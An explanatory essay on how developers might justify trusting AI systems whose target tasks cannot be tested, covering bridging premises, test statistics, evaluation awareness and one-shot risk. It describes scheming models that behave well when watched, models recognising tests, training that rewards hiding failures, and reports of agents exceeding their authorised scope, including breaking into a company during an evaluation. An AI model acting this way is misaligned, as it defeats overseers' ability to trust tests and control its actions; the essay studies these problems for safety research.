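# Justifying trust in an AI system when testing cannot transfer

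## What does it mean to justify safety without testing in the target domain?

Engineers usually find out whether a machine is safe by building a version, watching it fail somewhere harmless, correcting the fault and trying again. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly do the same. Some uses of AI do not allow this, because a single failure might cause irreversible harm or because people might be unable to tell whether the system had failed. AI safety researchers therefore also look for reasons to trust a system that do not depend on having watched it do the job.

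Suppose a company is deciding whether to hand its safety research over to AI systems. The AIs would work out how to keep the next, more capable generation under human control, and then build it. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt's essay on this decision for Redwood Research, describes thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies working in parallel for months, each perhaps fifty times as fast as a person. People could not check the result, because much of the work is conceptual, closer to philosophy than to programming, and the relevant experts would need many months or years to go through several years' worth of it. The company also could not do a trial run of what Greenblatt calls "a regime we can't afford to run even once", because it includes steps, such as training a more powerful successor, where a badly behaved system could cause a catastrophe on the first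 attempt.

The months-long programme is the company's *target domain*, the situations in which safety matters and which nobody can test in advance. Its *test domain* is everything on which it can experiment and recover from failure, such as shorter tasks, tasks with known answers, and weaker systems. A test-domain result *transfers* if it also holds in the target domain. *Iteration*, the cycle of trying a design, seeing what fails, correcting it and trying again, is possible only in the test domain. The company can enlarge that domain. Greenblatt points out that it could run a trial a fifth as long as the real programme, and would then have to extrapolate over time by a factor of only five. But the trial would have to leave out the dangerous steps, and the experts would still struggle to judge the work.

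The most likely systems for such a job are language models, which take in text and produce more text. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers start with random numbers and have the network predict the next word in an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct words more likely. Further training rewards answers that people or other models rate highly, and solutions that a computer can check. Many recent models write out their working, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. Each new word depends on the words before it, so this text can serve as working memory. Developers choose the training and observe the model's behaviour, but nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows, so developers have to infer them.

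### Two senses of "a priori"

Philosophers call justification that does not depend on observation *a priori*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori* says that people can know a proposition *a priori* if they can know it independently of any experience beyond learning the language that expresses it. Knowledge that rests on experience is *a posteriori*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* contrasts "2 + 2 = 4" with the claim that two quarts of any liquid added to two quarts of any other make four quarts. Thinking is enough to establish the first claim. The second sounds just as safe but is false, and the counterexample is water and carbon tetrachloride.

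A priori justification is also fallible. Someone who adds up the figures on a tax return in her head has an a priori justification for the total, but she may check it with a calculator and find that she made a mistake.

Hardly any proposal for making AI safe is a priori in this strict sense. An argument that mixes a priori and a posteriori premises normally counts as a posteriori, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and an argument about a real machine always has at least one premise about the machine. This applies even to mathematical proof. In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer accepted that logic can establish what an algorithm does, but not what a program does, because a running program is a physical process. The computer scientist Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that this is only a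 problem for someone who thinks a proof makes testing unnecessary. Physicists also prove theorems about models of the world and use them to make good predictions. The engineers behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof for all its functions, still test its speed and the code that the proof assumes is correct, among other things.

The two disagree about how much the remaining premise matters, and the record of verified software better supports Paulson's view. But both still have to assume that the machine behaves as the mathematical model describes.

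AI safety researchers who speak of an a priori reason use the term in a weaker sense, to mean a reason to expect a method to work that does not depend on having seen it work in the target domain. Such a reason may rest on any amount of experience from elsewhere. For example, a doctor who knows how a poison acts has an a priori reason in this sense to expect an antidote to work on a patient nobody has yet treated, even though she learned everything she knows about poisons from observation.

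### The bridging premise

Arguments of this looser kind share a form. Here is one the company might use:

- Observation: on checkable tasks of up to a week, the system reported its failed experiments.
- Bridging premise: whatever makes it report failures on those tasks will operate in the months-long programme as well.
- Conclusion: it will report its failed experiments in the months-long programme.

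The observation may be beyond dispute and the conclusion still worthless, depending on the line between them. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, shows how much that line can matter. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, therefore all samples do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, therefore all samples do. The two inferences have the same form, yet chemistry textbooks rely on the first and the second is fragile. The difference lies in a fact about the material. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. (The "generally" is needed: sulphur comes in several forms with different melting points.)

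Norton argues that every inductive inference is justified by some local fact like this, never by its form. When an inference depends on a general rule, such as "what has held so far will go on holding", nobody can say how large the risk is. Once somebody states the fact on which the inference depends, other people can look for evidence about it. That fact needs support from some further fact, which needs support as well. Norton accepts this regress but denies that it does any harm. The company will therefore need evidence for its bridging premise too, and most of that evidence will have to come from the test domain.

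Work on AI evaluation has arrived at much the same structure. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that performance claims need substantive assumptions connecting test data to future use. Writing down a probability distribution over all possible conversations does not supply this connection, because future users may not follow it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) names three requirements: enough test cases to tell a signal from noise, test inputs that represent the real ones, and a pass that reflects a property of the system rather than its having learned to pass. Running even a hundred times as many week-long tasks would help the company meet only the first.

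The justification usually requires several inferences in a row. The company has to reason from the tasks it tried to other week-long tasks, from those to a months-long programme, and from the model it tested to the slightly later version it will run. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) treats each step, or "arrow", as a separate inference: "No amount of evidence under one arrow automatically fills another." The assumptions behind one step can also fail under the conditions of the next.

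The conclusion is also hard to establish. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) classes alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, as an "evidence-of-absence problem". The developer has to show that no unacceptable failure will occur, and cannot do this by pushing the system until it breaks, as crash testers do with cars. Tests already give misleading results in ordinary use, where people can at least look at what happened afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges current methods unreliable for assessing both what models can do and how they tend to behave.

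### Five grades of support

The support for bridging premises varies widely. The company's worry about unreported failures can serve as an example at each level, from strongest to weakest.

A *theorem* ranks at the top. The company routes every experiment through a small program that writes the outcome to a log, and proves that no sequence of requests from the AI can start an experiment without a log entry or alter an entry afterwards. The proof covers requests that nobody has thought of, so it holds however long the experiments continue. The company still has to check by observation that the hardware behaves as the proof assumes and that the AI has no other way of running experiments. Norton makes the general point that when evidence and a premise together entail a conclusion, whoever accepted the premise has already taken on the inductive risk. The theorem also does not establish whether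 the AI's summary of the log is honest.

The next kind of justification is a *known mechanism*. The company has no proof, but it has found the internal computation that leads the model to report a failure. The reports stop when the company disables that computation, and it has found nothing in the computation that depends on the length of the task. It does not know whether the same computation will still control reporting after months of work.

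A *structural constraint* requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Suppose one working session can pass information to the next only through notes that people can read. Any failure that later sessions must take into account then has to appear in the notes, whatever the model's goals are. The constraint fails if the notes can carry a meaning that people miss, or if the model can do its work without taking the failure into account in later sessions.

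With an *analogy*, the company looks at a different case that seems similar. The Redwood Research essay suggests using fields in which people already have a lot of experience, such as string theory, and controlling which past results the AI has seen. If the AI admits its dead ends in string theory, perhaps it will also admit them in safety research. This assumes that the two fields are alike in whatever affects honest reporting, and the company may not know what that is.

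In *bare extrapolation*, the company relies only on a plot of the share of failures reported at each task length. The share is 99 per cent for tasks lasting an hour, a day and a week, and the company extends the flat line to six months. Greenblatt would like a similar graph of how alignment on hard-to-check tasks varies with the quality of supervision in training, though he does not expect the measurements to be so clean. Even clean measurements would not explain why the line should stay flat.

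Medicine offers some support for this ranking. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares four ways of reasoning from laboratory animals to people, with the development of statins among its cases, and concludes that an extrapolation is more reliable the more directly it establishes that the mechanisms are similar. Reiss (2017) discusses a difficulty called the "extrapolator's circle", in which the experimental model and the target differ in ways that matter, and the target is harder to study, which is often why researchers used the model. A toxicologist who wants to know whether a result in rats holds for people has to know whether human digestion differs in the relevant way, but she can examine human digestion without exposing anyone to the poison. The company can examine its model's internals only as they are before the programme starts, not as they will be in month five.

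The grades rank only how well a premise is supported, not how important it is. If the programme depends on the AI's honesty, a decent analogy about that honesty may be more useful to the company than a theorem about the log.

### Where the premises come from

Some alignment researchers use the term *epistemic strategies* for ways of producing knowledge. Scientists make claims about the world and test them, while engineers tinker. Both methods require access to the system itself. If the system does not exist yet, researchers can apply them only to stand-ins, and must argue separately that the stand-ins are good ones. On this view, scientific and engineering methods remain useful but lose their privileged position. Researchers should borrow from any field that has learned to produce knowledge under difficult conditions, and should state which strategy they are using so that others can see where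 it might fail.

Arguments of this kind often borrow from theoretical computer science, the study of what computations can achieve and what resources they need. For example, Nick Bostrom argued informally that very different goals would all give a capable AI reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Alex Turner and colleagues proved a version of this claim: in environments with certain symmetries, if one shuffles which outcomes a goal rewards, most of the resulting goals favour such behaviour. Their result resembles smoothed analysis, which computer scientists use to explain why some algorithms with terrible worst cases run fast in practice. The terrible inputs are so rare that a small random change gets rid of them. In Turner's case, the harmless goals are the rare ones. The comparison also exposes the bridging premise that training picks goals more or less indiscriminately.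 If training could aim precisely at the rare harmless goals, the theorem would still be true but would no longer be a reason to worry about trained systems.

Another borrowed method is to apply impossibility results from an easier problem to a harder one. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops tracking what it stands for once somebody optimises it hard enough. The law is usually stated for a fixed target, but human values change. If changing values are harder to optimise for than fixed ones, then impossibility results for fixed values apply to changing values too. People dispute whether they are harder, and the rest of the argument depends on the answer.

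### Why a method should come with a reason

Greenblatt's advice in the Redwood Research essay is about how to choose among methods while still inside the test domain. The company will try many ways of training its systems and keep those that do well on its tests. If twenty methods are all useless and each has a one-in-twenty chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, and the company would then adopt a useless method because it passed. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, because the choice fits the quirks of the test. Longer testing does not prevent this if the test itself is flawed. For example, a method that teaches systems to please human judges will pass every test that humans mark.

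So he recommends methods whose workings the developers understand, or for which there are at least "reasonable a priori reasons for thinking the method would help". If the company can give a reason for only three of its twenty methods and tries only those, the chance of a lucky pass falls to about 14 per cent. The reason is also evidence that doesn't depend on selecting the best scores, provided the developers had it before they saw the scores. Researchers are good at finding explanations for whatever has just worked, and an explanation found that way adds no evidence.

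Greenblatt would use tests as well as reasons. Developers would iterate against one set of tests and then check a second set unlike the first. They would also choose methods under deliberately weakened supervision and see how much worse those methods look when better supervisors examine the results. He concedes that gaining enough understanding will be hard, especially for a company with only months to do it. Most of his discussion assumes that someone has separately ruled out *scheming*, in which a model behaves well under observation to pursue other aims later and could therefore pass all these tests.

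According to Greenblatt, methods that examine something other than behaviour, such as the model's internal computations, face the same problem. Someone would first have to test such a method on other cases, where its results can be compared with how the system behaves, and would then need a reason to think that the method transfers to the target domain.

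## Why might tests on available systems not carry over?

Suppose the company that may hand over its safety research gives its system 3,000 week-long tasks, checks every report, and never finds a concealed failure. If the system conceals something on a fraction p of such tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of a clean record over n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 per cent confidence, the company can rule out every p that makes this chance smaller than 5 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so this leaves rates up to about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 clean tasks, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.1 per cent.

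*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies the same arithmetic to eight widely used suites of test prompts. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, so a model that answers all of them harmlessly has a harm rate of at most 0.57 per cent. But a model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts would also have a 59 per cent chance of getting through AdvBench without a fault. To push that chance below 5 per cent, testers would need 2,995 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites has 2,100. For harms that occur once in a hundred prompts, 299 are enough. Developers can therefore get enough test cases for common faults, while rare ones are soon out of reach. (All these figures assume independent prompts. If testers write 25 variants of each prompt, and the answers to variants correlate at only 0.1, then 3,000 prompts are worth roughly 880.)

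Running more prompts does not make the test inputs represent the real ones, which is the paper's second requirement. The company's 0.1 per cent figure applies only to tasks drawn in the same way as the 3,000. If one task in a million gives the system a real opportunity to do something irreversible, the chance that 3,000 tasks include at least one is about 0.3 per cent. A system that took every such opportunity would therefore almost certainly have the same clean record as one that took none. To learn from random tasks that the system misuses fewer than one in a thousand of its opportunities, the company would need to observe 3,000 opportunities, which would require about three billion tasks.

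A general inequality connects the two domains:

target risk ≤ test risk + total variation distance

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the two domains in the probability of any set of situations. It is 0 if every situation is equally common in both, and 1 if they have no situation in common. To show that the target risk exceeds the test risk by at most this distance, let h(x) be the probability that the system fails in situation x, and let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of x in the target domain and in the tests. The target risk minus the test risk is the sum of h(x)(P(x) − Q(x)) over all situations. Situations that are more common in the tests cannot increase this sum. Each of the others adds at most P(x) − Q(x), because h(x) is at most 1, and those differences add up to the total variation distance.

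With a test risk of 0.1 per cent and a distance of 0.02, the target risk is at most 2.1 per cent, which might be tolerable. If the domains do not overlap, the distance is 1 and the upper bound is 100.1 per cent, which rules nothing out. A better formula would not help, since a system could fail in exactly the situations the tests leave out. Excluding that possibility requires a bridging premise. The inequality also uses the same h on both sides, so it assumes that the company will run the system it tested.

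The red-team paper compared two suites of test prompts with 9,089 queries from real users, and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Because the suites are meant to imitate attackers rather than ordinary users, this difference does not show that they are poor tests. The paper identifies no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. The third requirement, that a pass reflects a lasting property of the model, is also in doubt, because attackers can get round a model's refusals by putting the same request in the past tense or in another language.

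### The option that nobody can offer

The company's tests leave out steps that are too dangerous to try, such as training a successor. If safety depends on the system not sabotaging that successor, the company cannot test whether it would do so by giving it the opportunity.

In the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "generalization without room for mistakes" to describe the problem of getting good behaviour on dangerous inputs by training and testing on safe ones, with no chance to iterate after a failure. Developers would have to succeed repeatedly, since more powerful systems will bring new dangerous options. But Carlsmith doubts that this would be so hard by itself. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had one. He thinks AI is harder because people cannot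 judge some of its behaviour, systems may work against the tests, and nobody understands their internal processes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put more weight on the missing option itself. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine someone who wants to make a co-worker dictator of the country and first tries him out as mock dictator of a town. The trial is a poor test because the townspeople can still beat him up, and nothing he can do there resembles ordering the army to oversee the next election.

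Developers might persuade a system that it has found a way to take over, and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the trick works only on an AI weak enough to fall for it, and that hearing about a weapon differs from having built one and understanding it in detail. This is a good reason not to treat a fake opportunity as equivalent to a real one, but a weaker reason to ignore the result, since a system that tries to use a fake opportunity has revealed something bad about itself.

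Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, describes a similar problem with cars. Volkswagen programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators caught the company by testing cars on the road and by working out how the "defeat device" operated. For an AI, the first method would mean giving it a real chance to take power, and the second requires an understanding of its internals that people mostly lack.

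### Systems that can recognise a test

Unlike the Volkswagen engines, whose programmers had to specify what a test looks like, language models can often recognize one themselves. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. It can distort results in both directions. A model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested, or badly because it has noticed that nothing in the simulation is real.

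In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well twelve models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, showed each model a transcript, and asked it up to five questions about where the conversation came from. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored the highest of that company's models.

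If anything can tell tests from real use, the two differ in distribution. An AUROC of 0.89 requires a total variation distance of at least about 0.53. For a collection of tests like this one, the inequality therefore could not guarantee a real failure rate below about 53 per cent, even if the system passed every test. The distance between the inputs alone may be smaller, because the transcripts include the replies, and Li and colleagues found that some models' replies look more like real use regardless of the judge.

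The researchers asked models directly, so the study measured whether they can recognise a test but not how often they suspect one unprompted. Models that reason in writing sometimes mention that they may be being tested. Li and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that such mentions rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also cite work on OpenAI's model o3, in which this kind of reasoning emerged from training aimed only at ability. A model can therefore start looking for tests without developers teaching it about them.

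Counting a model's written mentions of being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it considers the possibility. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, an analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it considered the possibility of a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. In June 2026 Anthropic described evaluation awareness in the later Mythos 5 as significant and not always stated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models from other developers, all with publicly available weights, and found that every one internally represents the difference between tests and deployment. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model talked about being tested so often that the results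 would have been unreliable.

It is less clear whether models act on this recognition. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed the internal signals associated with awareness and safety-relevant behaviour changed too. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), however, cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found that only five of twenty-five models had a gap above 1 per cent between how readily they complied when they thought they were being observed and when they did not. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that awareness expressed in words has little effect on behaviour.

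These findings are reassuring about present models in the situations that researchers tried. They are less reassuring about a scheming model, which would have a reason to behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching. The red-team paper explains how such a model could undermine even a well-designed test. Suppose testers first try their methods on a model they know to be harmful, and get harmful behaviour nine times out of ten. They then get none from the model they want to release. If the second model recognises the test and the first did not, the nine-in-ten success rate overstates how strongly this result suggests that the second model is harmless.

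### Systems unlike those anyone has tested

Even a perfectly realistic test gives the company evidence only about the system it tested, and the programme is supposed to produce a more capable one. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the history of AI into Before and After the point where a system becomes able to kill its makers if it prefers to. Alignment has to hold After, but all testing with room for failure happens Before. Applying the results to later systems requires a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, and nobody can have tested that theory in the conditions where it matters.

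They compare this with Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions in many fields. Someone who used it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would have missed, because the theory leaves out relativity. The warnings were small, such as an oddity in Mercury's orbit, and would have seemed trivial beside the theory's successes. The example shows that a great deal of evidence can be compatible with failure in a new regime, but not how often this happens. Newton's laws also worked in many settings where nobody had tried them before.

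*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky's essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), gives a more ordinary example. NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it should have entered orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had experience from earlier probes, but a vacuum chamber on Earth could not reproduce eleven months without gravity. The company's programme could likewise fail because of something that builds up over months, which no week-long task would reveal.

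Carlsmith adds that the test domain shrinks as systems improve. Developers can safely talk to a model that is bad at manipulating people. If a model were extremely good at it, even an ordinary conversation might already be dangerous, which would rule out one of the simplest experiments on a new kind of system. Other data is unavailable whatever the risk. For example, nobody can observe how a system would behave in a world where somebody has cured cancer. Some researchers hope that a theory of how training generalises could fill these gaps.

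### Faults that the designers do not see

Iteration also requires that people notice when something has gone wrong, and they may miss it even in the test domain. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) gives an example. A software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard, and they find that the easiest way is to stop the software from reporting its errors. The dashboard improves, but customers have as many problems as before, and the executive has lost the information he would need to fix them.

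Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, does the same. It corrects the faults that raters see, but it also rewards answers whose faults they miss. Because people tend to overlook the same kinds of mistake, training will push the model towards those mistakes. The model need not be cunning for this to happen. If the company rewards its system whenever a checker finds no concealed failure, it rewards both honest reports and better concealment, and either would produce the clean record over 3,000 tasks.

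Carlsmith agrees that mistaken rewards can give a model bad motives, but points out that a model that has learned to cheat on its tasks will not necessarily try to take over the world when it can. Nobody yet knows which errors in training lead to which behaviour later, so the danger from mistaken rewards is uncertain.

Some faults stay hidden because nobody thinks to look for them. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, gets one that works as promised, and shares the plans. He never thought to ask whether people could easily turn it into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test could not have shown its harm to people, which appeared only after decades of large-scale use.

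A better-informed adviser would help only if its advice could be checked. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy mix manure, charcoal and brimstone. One AI tells him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ceremony lets the enemy see distant places. The lord does not know enough chemistry to judge between them, even if they debate. He could try the recipe himself, but that would mean mixing explosives on the instructions of an AI he has no reason to trust.

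The company would be in the lord's position with much of its system's conceptual research, where it is often hard even to say what success would look like. Wentworth quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the difference between getting Bob to vote for Alice and helping Bob decide whether he should. Trial and error can show which arguments win Bob's vote, since anyone can count votes, but it cannot show in the same way whether electing Alice would help bring about the society Bob wants.

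### How much can experiments teach?

Many researchers who accept all these obstacles still expect to learn most of what they need by experiment. In a passage quoted by a commenter on *Irretrievability*, Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try, which Christiano accepts, with the claim that earlier experiments and failures can teach nothing about it, which he rejects. The same commenter quotes the researcher Sam Marks, who expects that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to study and correct the problem.

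Carlsmith makes the most careful version of the case in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He notes that drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because if the water is poisoned the drinker will not get to learn from the mistake. People drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. The probability of failure is what matters, and people can reduce it by working on similar problems where less is at stake, as NASA did before it landed astronauts on the Moon at the first attempt. AI developers could do the same, and might even catch a system in a failed attempt to take over. Carlsmith also thinks that some critical tries are avoidable. If the rest of the world stays strong enough, no single AI will be able to seize control, though he considers it much harder to ensure that no group of AIs could do so together. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* similarly argues that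 developers can catch and correct a misaligned model even if they cannot solve alignment. Developers have also proposed other ways to narrow the gap between test and target.

AI systems are also unusually good subjects for experiment. As Carlsmith points out, almost everything people know about human motives comes from watching behaviour, and experiments on humans are slow and expensive. Developers can test the same model in an enormous number of situations. If it blackmails someone in one of them, they can vary the situation until they know which detail matters, and repeat this at every stage of training. Carlsmith thinks AIs may soon have been tested far more than any human whom society trusts with something important.

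Skilled testers can also do much better than the rule of three suggests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives an invented example of a team that would break an unsafe model nine times out of ten, but an acceptable one only one time in ten. One failed attempt by this team is about as much evidence of safety as a clean run of 4,400 ordinary prompts. But the calculation assumes that the team knows its success rates for models like the one under test, and it may not if the model can recognise tests.

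Yudkowsky replies in *Irretrievability* that experiments do teach developers something, and that the question is whether they will learn enough. He gives the example of France, which learned a great deal from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, which would have won that war. In 1940, Germany came through the Ardennes. The French could survive each battle and learn from it, but they could not refight the war with better fortifications.

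The two sides disagree about how much of what developers learn in the test domain will still hold in the target domain. A commenter on the essay makes this point and adds that the essay's arguments don't establish how much will hold for AI. Historical examples can't establish it either, since the Moon landing succeeded and the Mars Observer failed. Another commenter points out that the German attack was also a single try, and it succeeded.

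Recent tests at OpenAI give a small measure of how well results on one test transfer to another. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test based on the incident, which gives a model a very hard or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra therefore appeared to be free of a serious fault that the test had exposed in Sol.

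*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical commentary, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra carried out simulated attacks on software suppliers in as many as 12 per cent of cases where the limits of its task were ambiguous. Astra's perfect score of zero on OpenAI's test therefore did not carry over to another test of much the same property. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment results. In September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Those tests caught the fault before release, but it was the same kind of fault that Astra's earlier score had seemed to rule out.

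## How much confidence can an untested argument carry?

The company's 3,000 clean tasks are evidence only about similar tasks. To reach a conclusion about the months-long programme, the company needs an argument, and that argument may contain a mistake. Suppose it concludes that the programme has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in catastrophe. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why the company should not believe that number, even if nobody can find a flaw in the reasoning. One in a billion is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Among a billion arguments that seem sound, many would have hidden flaws, so the chance that this one is flawed is far greater than one in a billion.

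### The chance of a flaw

The argument is either sound or flawed, and a disaster can happen in either case. The probability of a disaster is therefore the probability of "disaster and sound" plus the probability of "disaster and flawed". Writing each of these as a product gives:

P(disaster) = P(disaster given sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster given flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument has a 0.1 per cent chance of a flaw, and the risk is 1 per cent if it is flawed. Then:

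0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The result is about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the figure in the argument. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the company refined its calculation until the first term was zero, the total would fall by only about a hundredth of one per cent. (Ord and colleagues' own example has a risk of one in a thousand if the argument is flawed, which gives about one in a million.)

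An estimate of 0.1 per cent for the chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if they examined all of them as closely as the top journals do, and many flawed papers don't warrant retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and transcription. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain errors. One analysis of an earlier particle collider used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of one type of disaster was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent.

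Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into three kinds. The theory can be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The theory can be adequate, but the model that applies it to the case can leave something out. Or the calculation can be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

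The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. If a mistake makes a safety argument worthless, the company is back to the risk it would have estimated without the argument, because the mistake itself does not create a danger. This suggests a rough limit on how much one argument can reduce the estimated risk. If it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being worthless, the reduction is at most a factor of a hundred.

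That limit matters more for AI than for colliders, because few physicists saw much reason to expect a collider disaster in the first place. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". If the company would put the risk of its programme at 20 per cent without the argument, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument is worthless, the risk cannot fall below 1 per cent, whether the risk according to the argument is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

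Extra uncertainty could lower most risk estimates as easily as raise them, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Ord and colleagues also apply this reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value, a reported risk of one in a billion would still rise to about one in ten million.

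### Three calculations about physical disasters

During the Second World War, some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and make the nuclei around them fuse. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes LA-602, a 1946 report by three scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. The report concluded that such a chain reaction was unlikely because "energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions". By then nuclear bombs had already exploded without igniting the air, but the report also considered much larger bombs that nobody had built.

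The calculation compares how fast hot air gains energy from fusing nuclei with how fast it loses energy as electrons radiate it away. The fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the scientists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei reacted whenever they collided, that each reaction released as much energy as the most dangerous one, and that all the energy stayed where it was released. The losses were still larger. But the margin narrowed at very high temperatures, and the scientists asked for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation.

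Sixty years later, people worried that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, might produce tiny black holes or other objects that could destroy the Earth. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) answered in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, had already caused collisions at least as energetic without destroying the Earth. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision, and some with far more, have struck the Earth since it formed. This amounts to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes, and the Sun, with its larger surface, has been through about a billion.

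A cosmic ray hits a particle almost at rest, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth. In the LHC, two beams collide head-on, and a heavy new particle might be slow enough to stay. Because of this difference, Ellis and colleagues added further arguments. They expected any microscopic black hole to decay almost at once through Hawking radiation, though nobody had observed this directly. If black holes did not decay, electrically charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth. Neutral ones would have stopped inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are much denser, and those stars still exist.

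CERN, which runs the LHC, had already published a safety report in 2003. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, observes that the 2008 report shifted almost entirely to the cosmic-ray argument, and that the detailed calculation behind it depended on eight particular white dwarfs. A committee nevertheless called the result "proof". According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the report, cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. A probability that small can describe the risk only if the argument is sound, and the chance that the argument has a flaw is vastly larger.

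Ord and colleagues praised the layered arguments but did not think they settled the matter. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, the chance of it destroying the Earth must be below about 1.5 in ten million. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety arguments are flawed, the chance of disaster if they are flawed must be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify so low a figure without a further argument. A physicist who had no positive reason to expect a dangerous black hole might well think the figure justified, but this would rest on a judgement about how dangerous colliders seemed beforehand, which the safety report did not make.

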